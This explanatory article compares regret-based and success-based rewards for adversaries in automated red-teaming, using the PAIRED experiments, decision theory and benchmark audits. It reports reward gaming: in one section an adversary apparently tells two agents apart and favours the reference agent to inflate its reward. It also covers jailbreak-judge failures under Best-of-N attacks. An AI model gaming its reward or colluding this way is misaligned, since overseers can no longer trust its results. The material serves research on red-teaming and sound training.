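# Regret-based and success-based adversaries in automated red-teaming

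## Two ways to reward an adversary, and what can be wrong with a test case

Automated red-teaming tests an AI system, the target, by having a second program, the adversary, write test cases meant to make the target fail. Depending on the target, a test case may be a maze to cross, a faulty program to repair or a prompt meant to draw a forbidden answer out of a chatbot. If developers then train the target on these cases, the practice is called adversarial training. Automated red-teaming is attractive mainly because human testers are expensive. According to the short history in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), early systems prompted or fine-tuned a language model to write attacks directly, while later ones treated the job as a search problem or rewarded the adversary for novelty. *TriPlay-RL* itself trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together.

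The method usually runs as a loop. The adversary proposes a case, the target attempts it, and a scorer turns the attempt into a number. The adversary learns from that number by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and is updated so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Nobody shows the adversary what a good test case looks like, so it learns to write whatever gets a high reward.

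*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes one such loop for language-model applications with safety filters. A generator supplies G attack goals, the adversary writes K attacks for each goal, and the scorer grades how far the target complied in each of the G × K attempts. The update then compares attacks that share a goal. The scorer can be a fixed rule or a judge, which is a classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as a failure.

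### The success reward and regret

The obvious way to reward an adversary is the success reward, which it receives whenever the target fails, whatever the reason. If scores run from 0 to 1, the success reward is 1 minus the target's score. It produces stronger attackers. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning consistently made an attacker built on the small language model Qwen3-8B more effective than the untrained original, though its successful attacks were on average slightly less varied. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attributes a similar narrowing to the reward itself, because attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, and a reward for success alone kept pushing the attacker towards the more successful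 kind.

Regret is the alternative. It pays only for the part of the failure that a better policy would have avoided, where a policy is any rule for choosing what to do, including a trained model. Write U(π, θ) for the score that policy π can expect on test case θ. Then

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

The best possible score is rarely known in practice. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) made regret usable for training with an algorithm named PAIRED, which estimates regret by using the score of a second agent, the reference agent, in place of the best possible score. The table below uses invented scores to show how regret behaves when it can be computed exactly.

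| Test case | Best score any policy can expect | Target's expected score | Success reward | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard but passable | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Impossible | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Decided by a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The success reward is highest for the impossible case, while exact regret is highest for the hard but passable case and zero for the impossible case and the coin flip. The success reward minus regret is 1 minus the best achievable score, so the success reward equals regret plus a bonus for unavoidable failure. When a perfect score is achievable, the bonus is zero and the two rewards are equal.

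The coin flip has zero regret only if we choose the best policy before the coin lands. If we choose it afterwards, it scores 1 and the target has a regret of 0.5. An estimate based on a few lucky attempts can overstate regret in much the same way.

Exact regret also orders passable cases by difficulty if the score includes a bonus for speed. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, explain this using the example of a target that fails everything and a perfect reference agent. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of a maximum T scores 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With T at 250, a perfect agent scores 0.91 on a maze that takes 25 steps and 0.28 on one that takes 200. A target that fails both has a regret of 0.91 on the short maze and 0.28 on the long one, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze the target still fails. The success reward is the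 same for both mazes, and for a third whose goal is unreachable behind a solid wall. With pass-or-fail scores the ordering disappears, because the regret is then 1 for every passable case the target fails.

### The decision-theory origin

Both rewards come from mid-twentieth-century work on how to make decisions without knowing the probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald treated such a decision as a game against Nature, in which the decision maker acts as if Nature wanted the worst outcome. This led to his maximin rule, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that maximin maximises the lowest welfare an action can yield in any state of the world, while minimax regret minimises the largest shortfall, across states, from the best action for each state. Dennis and colleagues applied this framework to training, with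 policies as the actions and test cases as the states. Unlike Wald's imagined opponent, the adversary in red-teaming exists, and developers choose its reward.

A small example from Dennis and colleagues shows that maximin and minimax regret can pick very different policies. Policy A scores 0 on both of two cases. Policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other, where the best possible score is 0. Maximin picks A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1, even though A never succeeds. Minimax regret picks B because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

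*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares minimax regret with other decision rules by the axioms each satisfies. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) notes that both maximin and minimax regret violate a strong dominance principle, under which an option at least as good in every state and better in one must rank higher. Minimax regret also violates expansion consistency, which requires that adding an option not change how two existing options rank. Suppose one option pays 8 or 2 depending on the state, and another pays 1 or 7. Their largest regrets are 5 and 7, so the first ranks higher. Adding a third option that pays 0 or 12 changes those regrets to 10 and 7, so the second now ranks higher, even though the third, with a largest regret of 8, is not chosen. The regret of a test case likewise depends on which policies count as available,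 so when one reference agent stands in for all of them, choosing that agent is a design decision.

### Three defects

It is tempting to call every bad test case "unfixable", but the word runs together three defects with different causes.

A case is unsolvable when no policy can pass it. The standard example is a maze with a walled-off goal, where exact regret is zero by definition. A developer can also handle such mazes without changing the reward, by running a path search from start to goal and discarding any maze without a route. This is a validity check, a rule or program that rejects malformed cases before anyone uses them, regardless of the reward the adversary would have received.

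Other cases have an answer that the target can reach only by luck or by knowing something hidden. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains examples. In its 500 repair tasks from public Python projects, a model reads a problem description and hidden tests check its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task based on a code change that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The description mentioned only one issue but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed that one and failed. Another task required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning showed that it had information from the project's release notes.

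In the remaining kind of bad case, the scorer is wrong. The tests for a task from the code checker Pylint imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working repair with any other function name failed. This is similar to a hidden requirement, but here a sound repair can get a false score. In the SymPy task, the failing score was accurate because two bugs remained in the code, and the description was at fault. A scorer can also wrongly pass an incomplete repair when the tests check too little. Cases with a hidden, ambiguous or random answer and cases with a faulty scorer are both ill-posed, meaning that the result does not measure ability.

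Exact regret treats these defects differently, so whether it keeps test cases usable depends on the defect. It is zero on an unsolvable case and on a fair coin flip. When the answer is hidden but fixed, a target that could not have known the name `edit_only` has a regret of 1, because some possible policy happens to use that name and scores 1. A faulty scorer corrupts both scores in the subtraction. If it rejects every attempt, the measured regret is zero. If it accepts only one arbitrary style of answer, the measured regret is large for a target that did nothing wrong.

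These flaws are not rare, even in tasks that no adversary wrote. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced unstated implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality missing from the description. The problems had already passed a human validity check, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI chose the audited problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the figures do not describe the whole benchmark, but an adversary rewarded for success selects cases the same way.

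OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best pass rate OpenAI cites on the same 731 tasks is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. A filter that discards only tasks nobody passes would have kept those.

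### What bad cases cost

Unsolvable cases waste training. In a common family of methods, the target makes several attempts at one task, and the update strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none beats the average and the target learns nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this problem in four training algorithms, including its own. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, records a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task.

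A solvable task that is far too hard for the target also produces only zero rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search problem that their starting model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity or finer credit for individual steps all failed to get learning started. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. A training case therefore needs to be more than solvable, and it is useful in itself that exact regret steers the adversary towards the easiest maze the target fails.

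When a test case has a hidden or random answer, the target occasionally earns reward by guessing, and the update then reinforces a guess that was right only by chance. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model that can earn reward only by succeeding always does better to gamble than to fall back on a safe action, even where a wrong move could corrupt a database. They trained models to fall back when acting would be unreliable, and the models largely kept their ability to solve tasks.

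Faulty scorers inflate the failure rates that red-teamers report. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The judges did little better than chance. The sample was difficult because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the plain refusals that make up most replies would presumably be easier to classify. But reported failure rates depend on the flagged replies.

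The distortion grows with the number of attempts. An attack called Best-of-N makes random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 replies, and researchers usually count it as a success if the judge flags any one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, independently each time. After 1,000 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful. Polling several judges did not solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Collecting several flagged replies to the same request before counting the target as broken helped more.

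## PAIRED in mazes and a simulated robot: where the solvability claim comes from

The claim that regret keeps test cases solvable comes from PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues developed to train agents on a wide range of tasks without writing each task by hand. A developer supplies an unfinished environment, such as an empty grid, and a program decides where to put the walls, the starting point and the goal. An earlier method, domain randomisation, chooses these positions at random, but random walls rarely form the corridors and rooms an agent might meet later. Another, minimax training, leaves the choice to an adversary with the success reward, but the adversary can earn the maximum by walling off the goal.

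### How one round works

PAIRED trains three neural networks together: the adversary, the target and the reference agent. In the maze experiments, each round has four steps.

1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 × 13 = 169 cells. It sees the whole grid and picks one cell at a time, first for the start, then for the goal, then 50 times for a piece of wall. Picking an occupied cell for a wall has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls.
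2. The target and the reference agent each attempt the maze several times. They see only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and the direction they face, so they have to search for the goal.
3. The program computes the estimated regret, which is the reference agent's best score minus the target's average score.
4. The adversary receives the estimated regret as its reward, and all three networks update.

Suppose each agent makes four attempts at a maze whose goal is 50 steps away. The target reaches the goal once, after 100 steps, which scores 0.64 under the formula given earlier, so its average is 0.16. The reference agent reaches the goal twice, after 50 and 150 steps, and its best score is 0.82. The estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.16 = 0.66. Using the reference agent's average of 0.32 instead would lower the estimate to 0.16. Dennis and colleagues found that using the best attempt made the reward less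 noisy and rewarded the adversary more accurately for difficult but solvable mazes.

In the published algorithm, the reference agent's reward is also the regret, and the target's is the negative of the regret. Neither agent can affect the other's score, so on any maze each does best by reaching the goal quickly. Training both agents on the ordinary maze score produced more complex behaviour, probably because chance variation in the other agent's score adds noise to the regret. But for the tests on unfamiliar mazes, the best settings trained the agents on regret. The best settings in both experiments also replaced negative regret estimates with zero. Without that change, an impossible maze would give the adversary a higher reward than a maze that the target solves and the reference agent does not.

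### Why an impossible maze pays nothing

If walls enclose the goal, every attempt by either agent scores zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, however weak the reference agent is and however many attempts it makes. Maze scores are never negative, so the estimate can be positive only if the reference agent reached the goal at least once. A positive estimate therefore proves that the maze has a route to the goal. A high success reward does not prove this, because that reward is highest when no agent reaches the goal.

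A reward of zero is harder to interpret, because the adversary earns it for an impossible maze, for a maze that is still too hard for the reference agent, and for a maze that both agents always solve equally fast. The adversary earns more than zero only when the reference agent's best score beats the target's average. This can happen even in mazes the target also solves, if it solves them more slowly or less often.

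Among mazes that the target always fails, the speed bonus gives the easiest ones the highest regret, as in the earlier example of a 25-step and a 200-step maze. Suppose the target in that example learns to solve the short maze, but takes 40 steps. Its regret there drops from 0.91 to about 0.05, so the long maze, where regret is still 0.28, becomes the better choice for the adversary. Jaques and Dennis describe the result as a curriculum in which the adversary has to move on to a slightly harder maze each time the target masters one. In actual training the reference agent is also learning, so the curriculum can advance only as far as the reference agent does.

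### Theorem 1: when minimax regret solves everything solvable

Dennis and colleagues back the intuition with several theorems. Theorem 1 concerns the minimax regret rule itself, before any training comes into it. It has three premises:

- Every score is either a success or a failure, and the lowest success is higher than the highest failure.
- The scores within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes.
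- A single policy exists that succeeds on every case where success is possible.

If all three premises hold, any policy that minimises the worst regret also succeeds wherever success is possible. Let C be the gap between the lowest payoff for success and the highest payoff for failure. The policy in the third premise always has a regret below C. Its regret is at most the spread among success payoffs on a solvable case and the spread among failure payoffs on an unsolvable one, and both spreads are smaller than C. A policy that fails a solvable case has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

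The two-policy example from the introduction to decision theory meets these premises if scores from 75 to 100 count as success and scores from −1 to 0 as failure:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Case 2 is unsolvable, since both policies fail it, yet it alone makes maximin choose the useless policy A. Under minimax regret, the case counts for only one point.

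A larger example in the same appendix shows that random training can also go wrong. One policy scores 75 on each of five cases, which counts as success on all five. Five other policies each score 100 on four cases and 0 on the remaining one, which is a different case for each policy. If all cases are equally likely, each of these five policies averages 80 and beats the reliable policy. Changing the mix of cases does not help, because under any mix at least one of the five averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy, whose largest regret is 25, over the others, whose largest regret is 100.

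That result depends on excluding policies that act at random. A policy that picks one of the five unreliable policies at random before each attempt averages 80 on every case. Its regret is 20, lower than the reliable policy's 25, although it fails one attempt in five. The proof of Theorem 1 covers only policies that either always pass or always fail a given case, but neural networks trained by reinforcement learning usually choose their actions partly at random.

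The argument depends most on the third premise, which requires one policy to solve every case without being told which case it faces. This is a stronger requirement than each case being solvable by some policy. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that some environments make this impossible, for instance when two cases look identical to the target but require different actions. Even in ordinary mazes the premise is an assumption, because an agent that sees 25 cells at a time has to search for the goal and may run out of steps before finding it.

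The second premise is false for the mazes in the paper. A success on the last permitted step scores 0.1 and an almost immediate one scores nearly 1, so two successes can differ by about 0.9, while the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. This can change which policy is best under minimax regret. For example, one policy might solve a 25-step maze in 150 steps and a 200-step maze in 200. Its largest regret is 0.45, from being slow on the short maze. Another policy might solve the short maze in 25 steps but never solve the long one, for a largest regret of 0.28. The second policy is better under minimax regret, even though it fails a solvable maze. A speed bonus worth less than half the full score would satisfy the premise and still give higher scores for shorter mazes.

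Later papers often state the result without all of these conditions. For example, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that a target at equilibrium must be able to solve all solvable levels if the scores meet the original paper's conditions. They state the condition that no failure may outscore a success, but do not mention that one policy must exist that can solve all those levels.

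### Theorems 2 and 10: what training would have to reach

By Theorem 2, the target's policy in the PAIRED game is a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. First, the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its own behaviour while the other two keep theirs. Second, the adversary and the reference agent are jointly playing a best response to the target, meaning that they could not gain even by changing together. The proof treats the adversary and the reference agent as one player. The game then has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses, so the classical minimax theorem for such games applies.

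A small example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose there are two kinds of solvable maze, but the target and the reference agent can currently solve only the first. The adversary builds only the first kind and gets zero reward. It would also get zero by switching to the second kind, since neither agent can solve it yet. The reference agent gains nothing by learning to solve mazes that never appear. This is an equilibrium, even though the target fails one of the two kinds. The adversary and the reference agent would have to change at the same time to leave this equilibrium.

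Theorem 10, in the appendix, drops the second condition and proves a weaker result, that at any Nash equilibrium the target scores at least as well as the reference agent on every case. Regret cannot be positive at equilibrium because the target could bring it to zero by copying the reference agent. If any other case had positive regret, the adversary would switch to it. In the example with two kinds of maze, the theorem holds because both agents score zero on the second kind. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the reference agent is weak.

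By Theorem 10, no case gives the adversary a payoff above zero at equilibrium. Theorem 2 also requires that the adversary and the reference agent cannot gain by changing their strategies together. If both conditions hold, no policy outscores the target on any case. So, provided the adversary and the reference agent choose independently of each other, both conditions can hold only where a single policy is the best possible on every case. The mazes have no such policy, because two mazes can look the same from the start but have their shortest routes in opposite directions. Training in these mazes therefore cannot satisfy Theorem 2's conditions exactly.

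PAIRED may not reach an equilibrium, because training several learners against each other does not always converge, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to a broader family of methods and stresses that its guarantees also apply only at an equilibrium, which training might never reach.

### What the theorems leave open about individual cases

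All of these theorems are about the trained target, and they don't guarantee that any particular maze the adversary builds, during training or afterwards, is solvable. If the adversary builds an impossible maze, it loses only the reward it could have earned with a better one.

Once the target matches the reference agent on every maze, regret is zero everywhere, and the adversary no longer loses reward by proposing an unsolvable maze. An open grid and a maze with the goal walled in both give it zero reward. Beukman and colleagues point out that successful training leads to this state when one policy can perform optimally on every level.

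The mazes the adversary builds at that point depend on other parts of the training set-up. Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping choices varied, and Dennis and colleagues used one for the adversary in their tests on unfamiliar mazes. When every maze earns the adversary the same reward, only the bonus still affects its choices, and they become more random. This would do little harm in a grid with few walls, where most random mazes have a route, but in a domain where nearly all random cases are broken, the adversary would produce mostly broken ones.

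A developer who needs every saved maze to be solvable can either keep only mazes with a positive reward, since the reference agent has solved them, or check each maze with a path search.

### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with three other ways of producing training mazes. One used the same adversary without a reference agent and rewarded it with the negative of the target's average score, which amounts to the success reward. Another used the same reward but drew the adversary and the target for each maze from small populations. The third placed everything at random. They searched equally thoroughly for good training settings for each method, and every result covers five training runs with different random seeds.

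In the first experiment, the shortest route from start to goal kept getting longer during training with PAIRED. The routes that agents solved also got longer, reaching an average of about 15 steps. With the success reward, with or without populations, agents solved mazes about as long as those they solved after random training. These results are consistent with the claim that regret leads to solvable mazes of growing difficulty. But they don't show what share of the mazes were impossible, because the average route length includes impossible mazes as zeros.

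The second experiment tested the trained agents on mazes they had never seen, with ten attempts per seed. All the methods did well in an empty grid, but the success-rewarded method was clearly worse in a grid with 50 scattered walls. The difference grew in the two hardest layouts, the spiral Labyrinth and the branching Maze. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the success-rewarded adversary solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

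These percentages come from only five seeds, so a solve rate of 40% could mean that two agents always succeeded and three always failed. Dennis and colleagues also chose the settings for this experiment partly by performance on a different maze and a different labyrinth, so layouts of this kind had already influenced training.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten runs per method and at most 25 walls per maze. The table shows their mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, next to the original solve rates.

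| Source of training mazes | Labyrinth, 2020 solve rate | Labyrinth, 2021 mean score | Maze, 2020 solve rate | Maze, 2021 mean score | Average over eight layouts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with estimated regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 0.3 | 18% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Adversary with success reward | 10% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random placement | 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PAIRED kept its advantage over the success reward but lost its advantage over random mazes. Jiang and colleagues trace part of the original result to an uneven comparison, in which PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50 walls and the random mazes had at most 25. When both could have 50, PAIRED did worse than random placement. Their runs were much shorter than the original ones, 250 million steps against 3 billion, so less training may account for some of PAIRED's lower scores. Even so, the evidence favours regret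 over success for rewarding an adversary, and it gives little reason to think that a PAIRED adversary is better than placing walls at random.

PAIRED's main weakness in these reruns was that its mazes were too simple. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the adversary settled on a narrow set of designs and built emptier grids as training went on. They attribute this to the difficulty of its learning problem, since it gets a single reward after placing the last object, with no indication of which placement helped, while the two agents keep changing. Adding an entropy bonus for the adversary and both agents raised the average solve rate over twelve test layouts from 0.24 to 0.45 with 25 walls, and from 0.21 to 0.52 with up to 60.

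### Regret as a filter on random mazes

The best method in Jiang and colleagues' experiments generated mazes at random, without a trained adversary. It estimated the regret of each maze and trained the target only on those with high estimates. After the same 250 million steps, it averaged 0.6 over the eight layouts.

Methods of this kind usually have no reference agent either, so they estimate regret from the target's own past scores. One common estimate is the target's highest score on a maze minus the score it is predicted to get. An impossible maze gets a low estimate because the target's highest score on it is always zero. A solvable maze that the target has never solved gets a low estimate for the same reason, so the filter tends to miss the mazes where the target has the most left to learn.

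In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. They found that the estimates tracked the target's solve rate more closely than its regret, and that much of the training went to levels the target had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it, so they attributed the problem to the approximation rather than the theory.

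Mead and colleagues tried to correct the bias with an estimate that favours harder levels. The estimate relies on a learned prediction of how well an agent could do from each position, so an impossible level can receive a high score if that prediction is too optimistic. They therefore added a rule that sets the score to zero for any level the target has never solved. This rule excludes impossible levels that would otherwise score highly, but it also excludes solvable levels that the target has not yet solved.

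### The hopper

Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on the hopper, a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary chose extra turning forces to apply to the robot's joints at every moment of an attempt. Its only input was the time, so the forces could not depend on what the robot did. The target and the reference agent faced the same sequence of forces.

The agents first practised for 100 rounds without an adversary. Over the next 300 rounds, the limit on the adversary's forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength, and then training continued with no further restriction. Once the success-rewarded adversary had full strength, it drove the target's reward to zero, and the reward stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary also lowered the target's reward but kept the task feasible. When Dennis and colleagues later changed the robot's mass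 and the friction of the ground, the PAIRED-trained agents performed better.

This is direct evidence for the incentive behind PAIRED. If the forces are so strong that no agent can hop, both agents score about zero and the adversary gets almost no reward, so it has a reason to leave the reference agent able to move. Difficulty is a matter of degree here, though, and no equivalent of a maze path search can show whether a sequence of forces was impossible to withstand.

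The experiment also points to limiting the adversary's strength as an alternative to regret. Earlier work with success-rewarded adversaries had kept such tasks feasible this way, and Dennis and colleagues needed a gradual limit to make that kind of training work. Such a limit acts as a validity check, but someone has to tune it for each task. Estimated regret adjusted the difficulty without that tuning, but required training a second agent.

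### Other ways of estimating regret

The appendix describes two variants of PAIRED meant to prevent a poor reference agent from holding back the adversary. In the first, a population of agents attempts each maze once, and the estimated regret is the best score in the population minus the average. The second uses two agents, and whichever does better on a maze serves as the reference agent. If the two score a and b, the estimated regret is the larger score minus the average, which equals |a − b|/2, so the adversary earns a reward whenever one agent succeeds and the other fails.

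Both variants produced less complex mazes than the original and did worse on the unfamiliar layouts, although their agents could still solve Labyrinth and Maze some of the time. Dennis and colleagues suggest that this is because a reference agent that changes from maze to maze cannot coordinate with the adversary in the way the joint best response in Theorem 2 requires. The comparison does not isolate that cause, since the variants also gave each agent only one attempt per maze, which makes the estimate noisier. The difference in results cannot come from basic protection against impossible mazes, because all three estimates are zero on such mazes and positive only when some agent has reached the goal.

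### When no maze pays anything

Regret can guide the adversary only after some maze has produced more reward than the others. Suppose that one random maze in ten has a route, and that an untrained reference agent finds it in one of every twenty such mazes. Then only one maze in 200 produces any reward, and a batch of 30 has an 86% chance of producing none. The agents learn nothing from such a batch, and the adversary gets no signal about which designs to abandon.

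Dennis and colleagues believe they saw this happen when they gave the adversary a different set of actions. The adversary went through the 169 cells in order, from top to bottom and left to right, and placed the start, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Placing the start or the goal again moved it to the new cell. The average length of the routes that agents solved dropped from about 15 steps to about 2. They suggest that an untrained adversary was more likely to produce impossible mazes with these actions, so the agents could not learn and no regret signal appeared.

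They offer this as a hypothesis, and simple arithmetic suggests another one. An adversary that picks each of the four actions equally often places about 42 walls, and random choices in the original version place about 43, so walls alone should make the two kinds of random maze about equally likely to be impossible. The positions of the start and the goal differ much more. In the four-action version, each new placement of the start or goal replaces the last, so both tend to end up near the final corner, on average only four cells apart in the order of placement. This may explain the short routes. Separating the two explanations would require counting how many of the early mazes were impossible.

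Whichever explanation is right, a regret reward needs some solvable cases to start from. Dennis and colleagues advise developers to choose the set of actions available to the adversary so that even random choices can produce solvable environments.

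## When the reference agent is weak or colludes: robot control and web pages

Estimated regret is a fair substitute for exact regret only if the reference agent attempts the same test case as the target and scores close to the best possible result. In the mazes, both agents always faced the same case because the adversary finished each maze before either agent entered it. An attempt to use PAIRED for robot control lacked that safeguard, and experiments with web pages showed the effects of a reference agent that is too weak.

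### An adversary that told the two agents apart

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. One gives previously unpublished details of a version of PAIRED that Dennis and colleagues tried on a simulated robot. The adversary could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. Training did not work, and the adversary appeared to tell the agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the target and making the task easier for the reference agent.

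The reward encourages this behaviour because the adversary can raise the estimated regret by helping the reference agent or by hindering the target. Suppose two equally skilled agents each score 0.9 when the joints move freely and 0 when the joints are almost locked. If both face the same resistance, the estimated regret is 0. If only the target's joints are almost locked, the estimate is 0.9 despite the agents' equal skill. The target learns nothing because it scores zero whatever it does. PAIRED rewards the reference agent for the same gap, so the reference agent has no incentive to prevent this.

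In the mazes, a positive estimate proved that the case was solvable, but here it proves only that the reference agent's version was. The target's version may have been impossible.

Nobody established how the adversary told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two agents began to move differently, so the robot's current state revealed which one was in control. The adversary could then push harder in states typical of the target, and the reference agent might have learned to return to states the adversary could identify. Their account gives no measurements of forces or scores, so it is evidence that collusion can happen but doesn't show how often.

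If that explanation is right, the target's regret was real in the narrow sense that the target could have avoided the push by moving exactly like the reference agent. A rule such as "push hard whenever the robot leans forward" is the same test case for both agents. But the target would then be learning to move in a way that doesn't trigger the push, rather than to withstand force. If the adversary could identify the agents directly, even an exact copy of the reference agent would have failed.

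The published hopper experiment prevented both problems by having the adversary choose forces without observing the robot and applying the same forces to both agents. But such an adversary cannot deliberately push the robot when it is off balance, and a tester might well want to know whether the robot is vulnerable to such pushes.

Another way to prevent favouritism is to do without a reference agent. Mead and colleagues have the adversary build each level while the target moves through it, so the adversary can receive rewards at many steps instead of only at the end. This adversary also acts during the attempt, but it has no second agent to favour because the regret estimates come from the target's own attempt.

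### Why "too hard" looks like "impossible"

Even an honest comparison goes wrong if the reference agent is weak. If we use expected scores, the best possible score cancels out of the subtraction:

estimated regret = reference agent's score − target's score = target's exact regret − reference agent's exact regret.

The estimate is therefore too low by the reference agent's own regret. That regret is zero on an impossible case, so the estimate is correct. On a solvable case it can be above zero, so a weak reference agent can make solvable cases look less rewarding to the adversary, while impossible ones look the same.

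The table shows this with invented scores. Its last column uses the two-agent variant described earlier, whose estimate is half the difference between the scores.

| Test case | Best possible score | Reference agent | Target | Exact regret | Estimated regret | Two-agent variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent does better | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Target does better | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
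| Only the target ever passes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Too hard for both | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Impossible | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The case that is too hard for both agents has the highest exact regret, but it gives the adversary no more reward than the impossible case.

If the target outperforms the reference agent on every solvable case, all of those cases have negative estimated regret, and an impossible case, with an estimate of zero, becomes the adversary's best choice. Jiang and colleagues explain that regret discourages unsolvable levels because their regret is at most 0. This holds for exact regret, which is never negative, so zero is the lowest reward the adversary can get. It doesn't always hold for estimated regret, which can be negative.

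Training could get stuck there. While the adversary builds only impossible cases, neither agent can change its score, and the adversary would lose reward by building anything else. No network gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is consistent with Theorem 10, which guarantees only that the target does at least as well as the reference agent. Theorem 2's coordination condition rules it out unless the target is already unbeatable on every case.

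Two details of PAIRED reduce the problem. The first is replacing negative estimates with zero, as Dennis and colleagues did in their best maze runs. The adversary then has no reason to prefer impossible cases to those where the target does better, but it also has no reason to avoid impossible cases. The second is using the reference agent's best attempt, which makes up for moderate weakness. If scores are pass-or-fail and the reference agent passes 60% of the time, its expected best score over four attempts is 1 − 0.4^4, or about 0.97. Against a target that passes 90% of the time, the estimate is then about 0.07 instead of −0.3. But neither detail rewards the adversary for a case that the reference agent never passes.

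### Web pages that were possible but too hard

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) encountered the problem of a weak reference agent in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, where they trained agents to fill in forms on simulated websites. The agent receives an instruction containing details such as a departure date and a destination. At each step it chooses an element of the page and a piece of information to type there. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, with small rewards for correct entries and a small penalty for every step.

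The adversary builds each site from 40 ready-made components. Twenty-six are active components, such as a date box, that each add a piece of information for the agent to enter. The others, such as banners and menus, are mostly distractions.

Ready-made components help keep the pages valid because each one keeps a label together with its box. An adversary that could combine any page elements might put the label "First Name" above a box meant for a username, and nobody could tell which entry was correct. In a follow-up, *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out that the adversary also cannot build an impossible task from these parts. Regret was therefore needed only to find pages of suitable difficulty, not to keep them solvable.

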